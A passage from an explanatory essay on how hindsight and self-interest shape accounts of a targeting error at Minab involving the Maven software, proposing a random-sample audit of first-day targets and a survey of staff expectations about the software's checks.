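Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe what came before it. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence presumably expected this for the other targets that day too. If the building in Minab had still been a barracks, they would have believed and decided the same, and probably nobody would have called it over-reliance. Those involved also have reasons to prefer certain explanations. Staff may find it easier to say that they trusted the software than that they did not check, while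 the company that sells the software benefits if people blame the data.

Even honest witnesses can be wrong about what they saw and thought, as some of the Berlin students were moments after a decision. Military investigators usually question witnesses weeks or months after an incident, when the witnesses already know the outcome.

The Pentagon could still learn more from Minab by checking a random sample of the other first-day targets, including those that reviewers removed from the list. Investigators could count how many rested on outdated intelligence and how many of those the reviewers had caught. If 5% of the entries were out of date, a sample of 200 would contain about ten. That is too few to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely, but enough to tell whether they caught nearly all such errors or almost none. Central Command could also ask its staff which checks they expect Maven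 to perform, and compare their answers with what the software does, before another failure changes how they remember their expectations.
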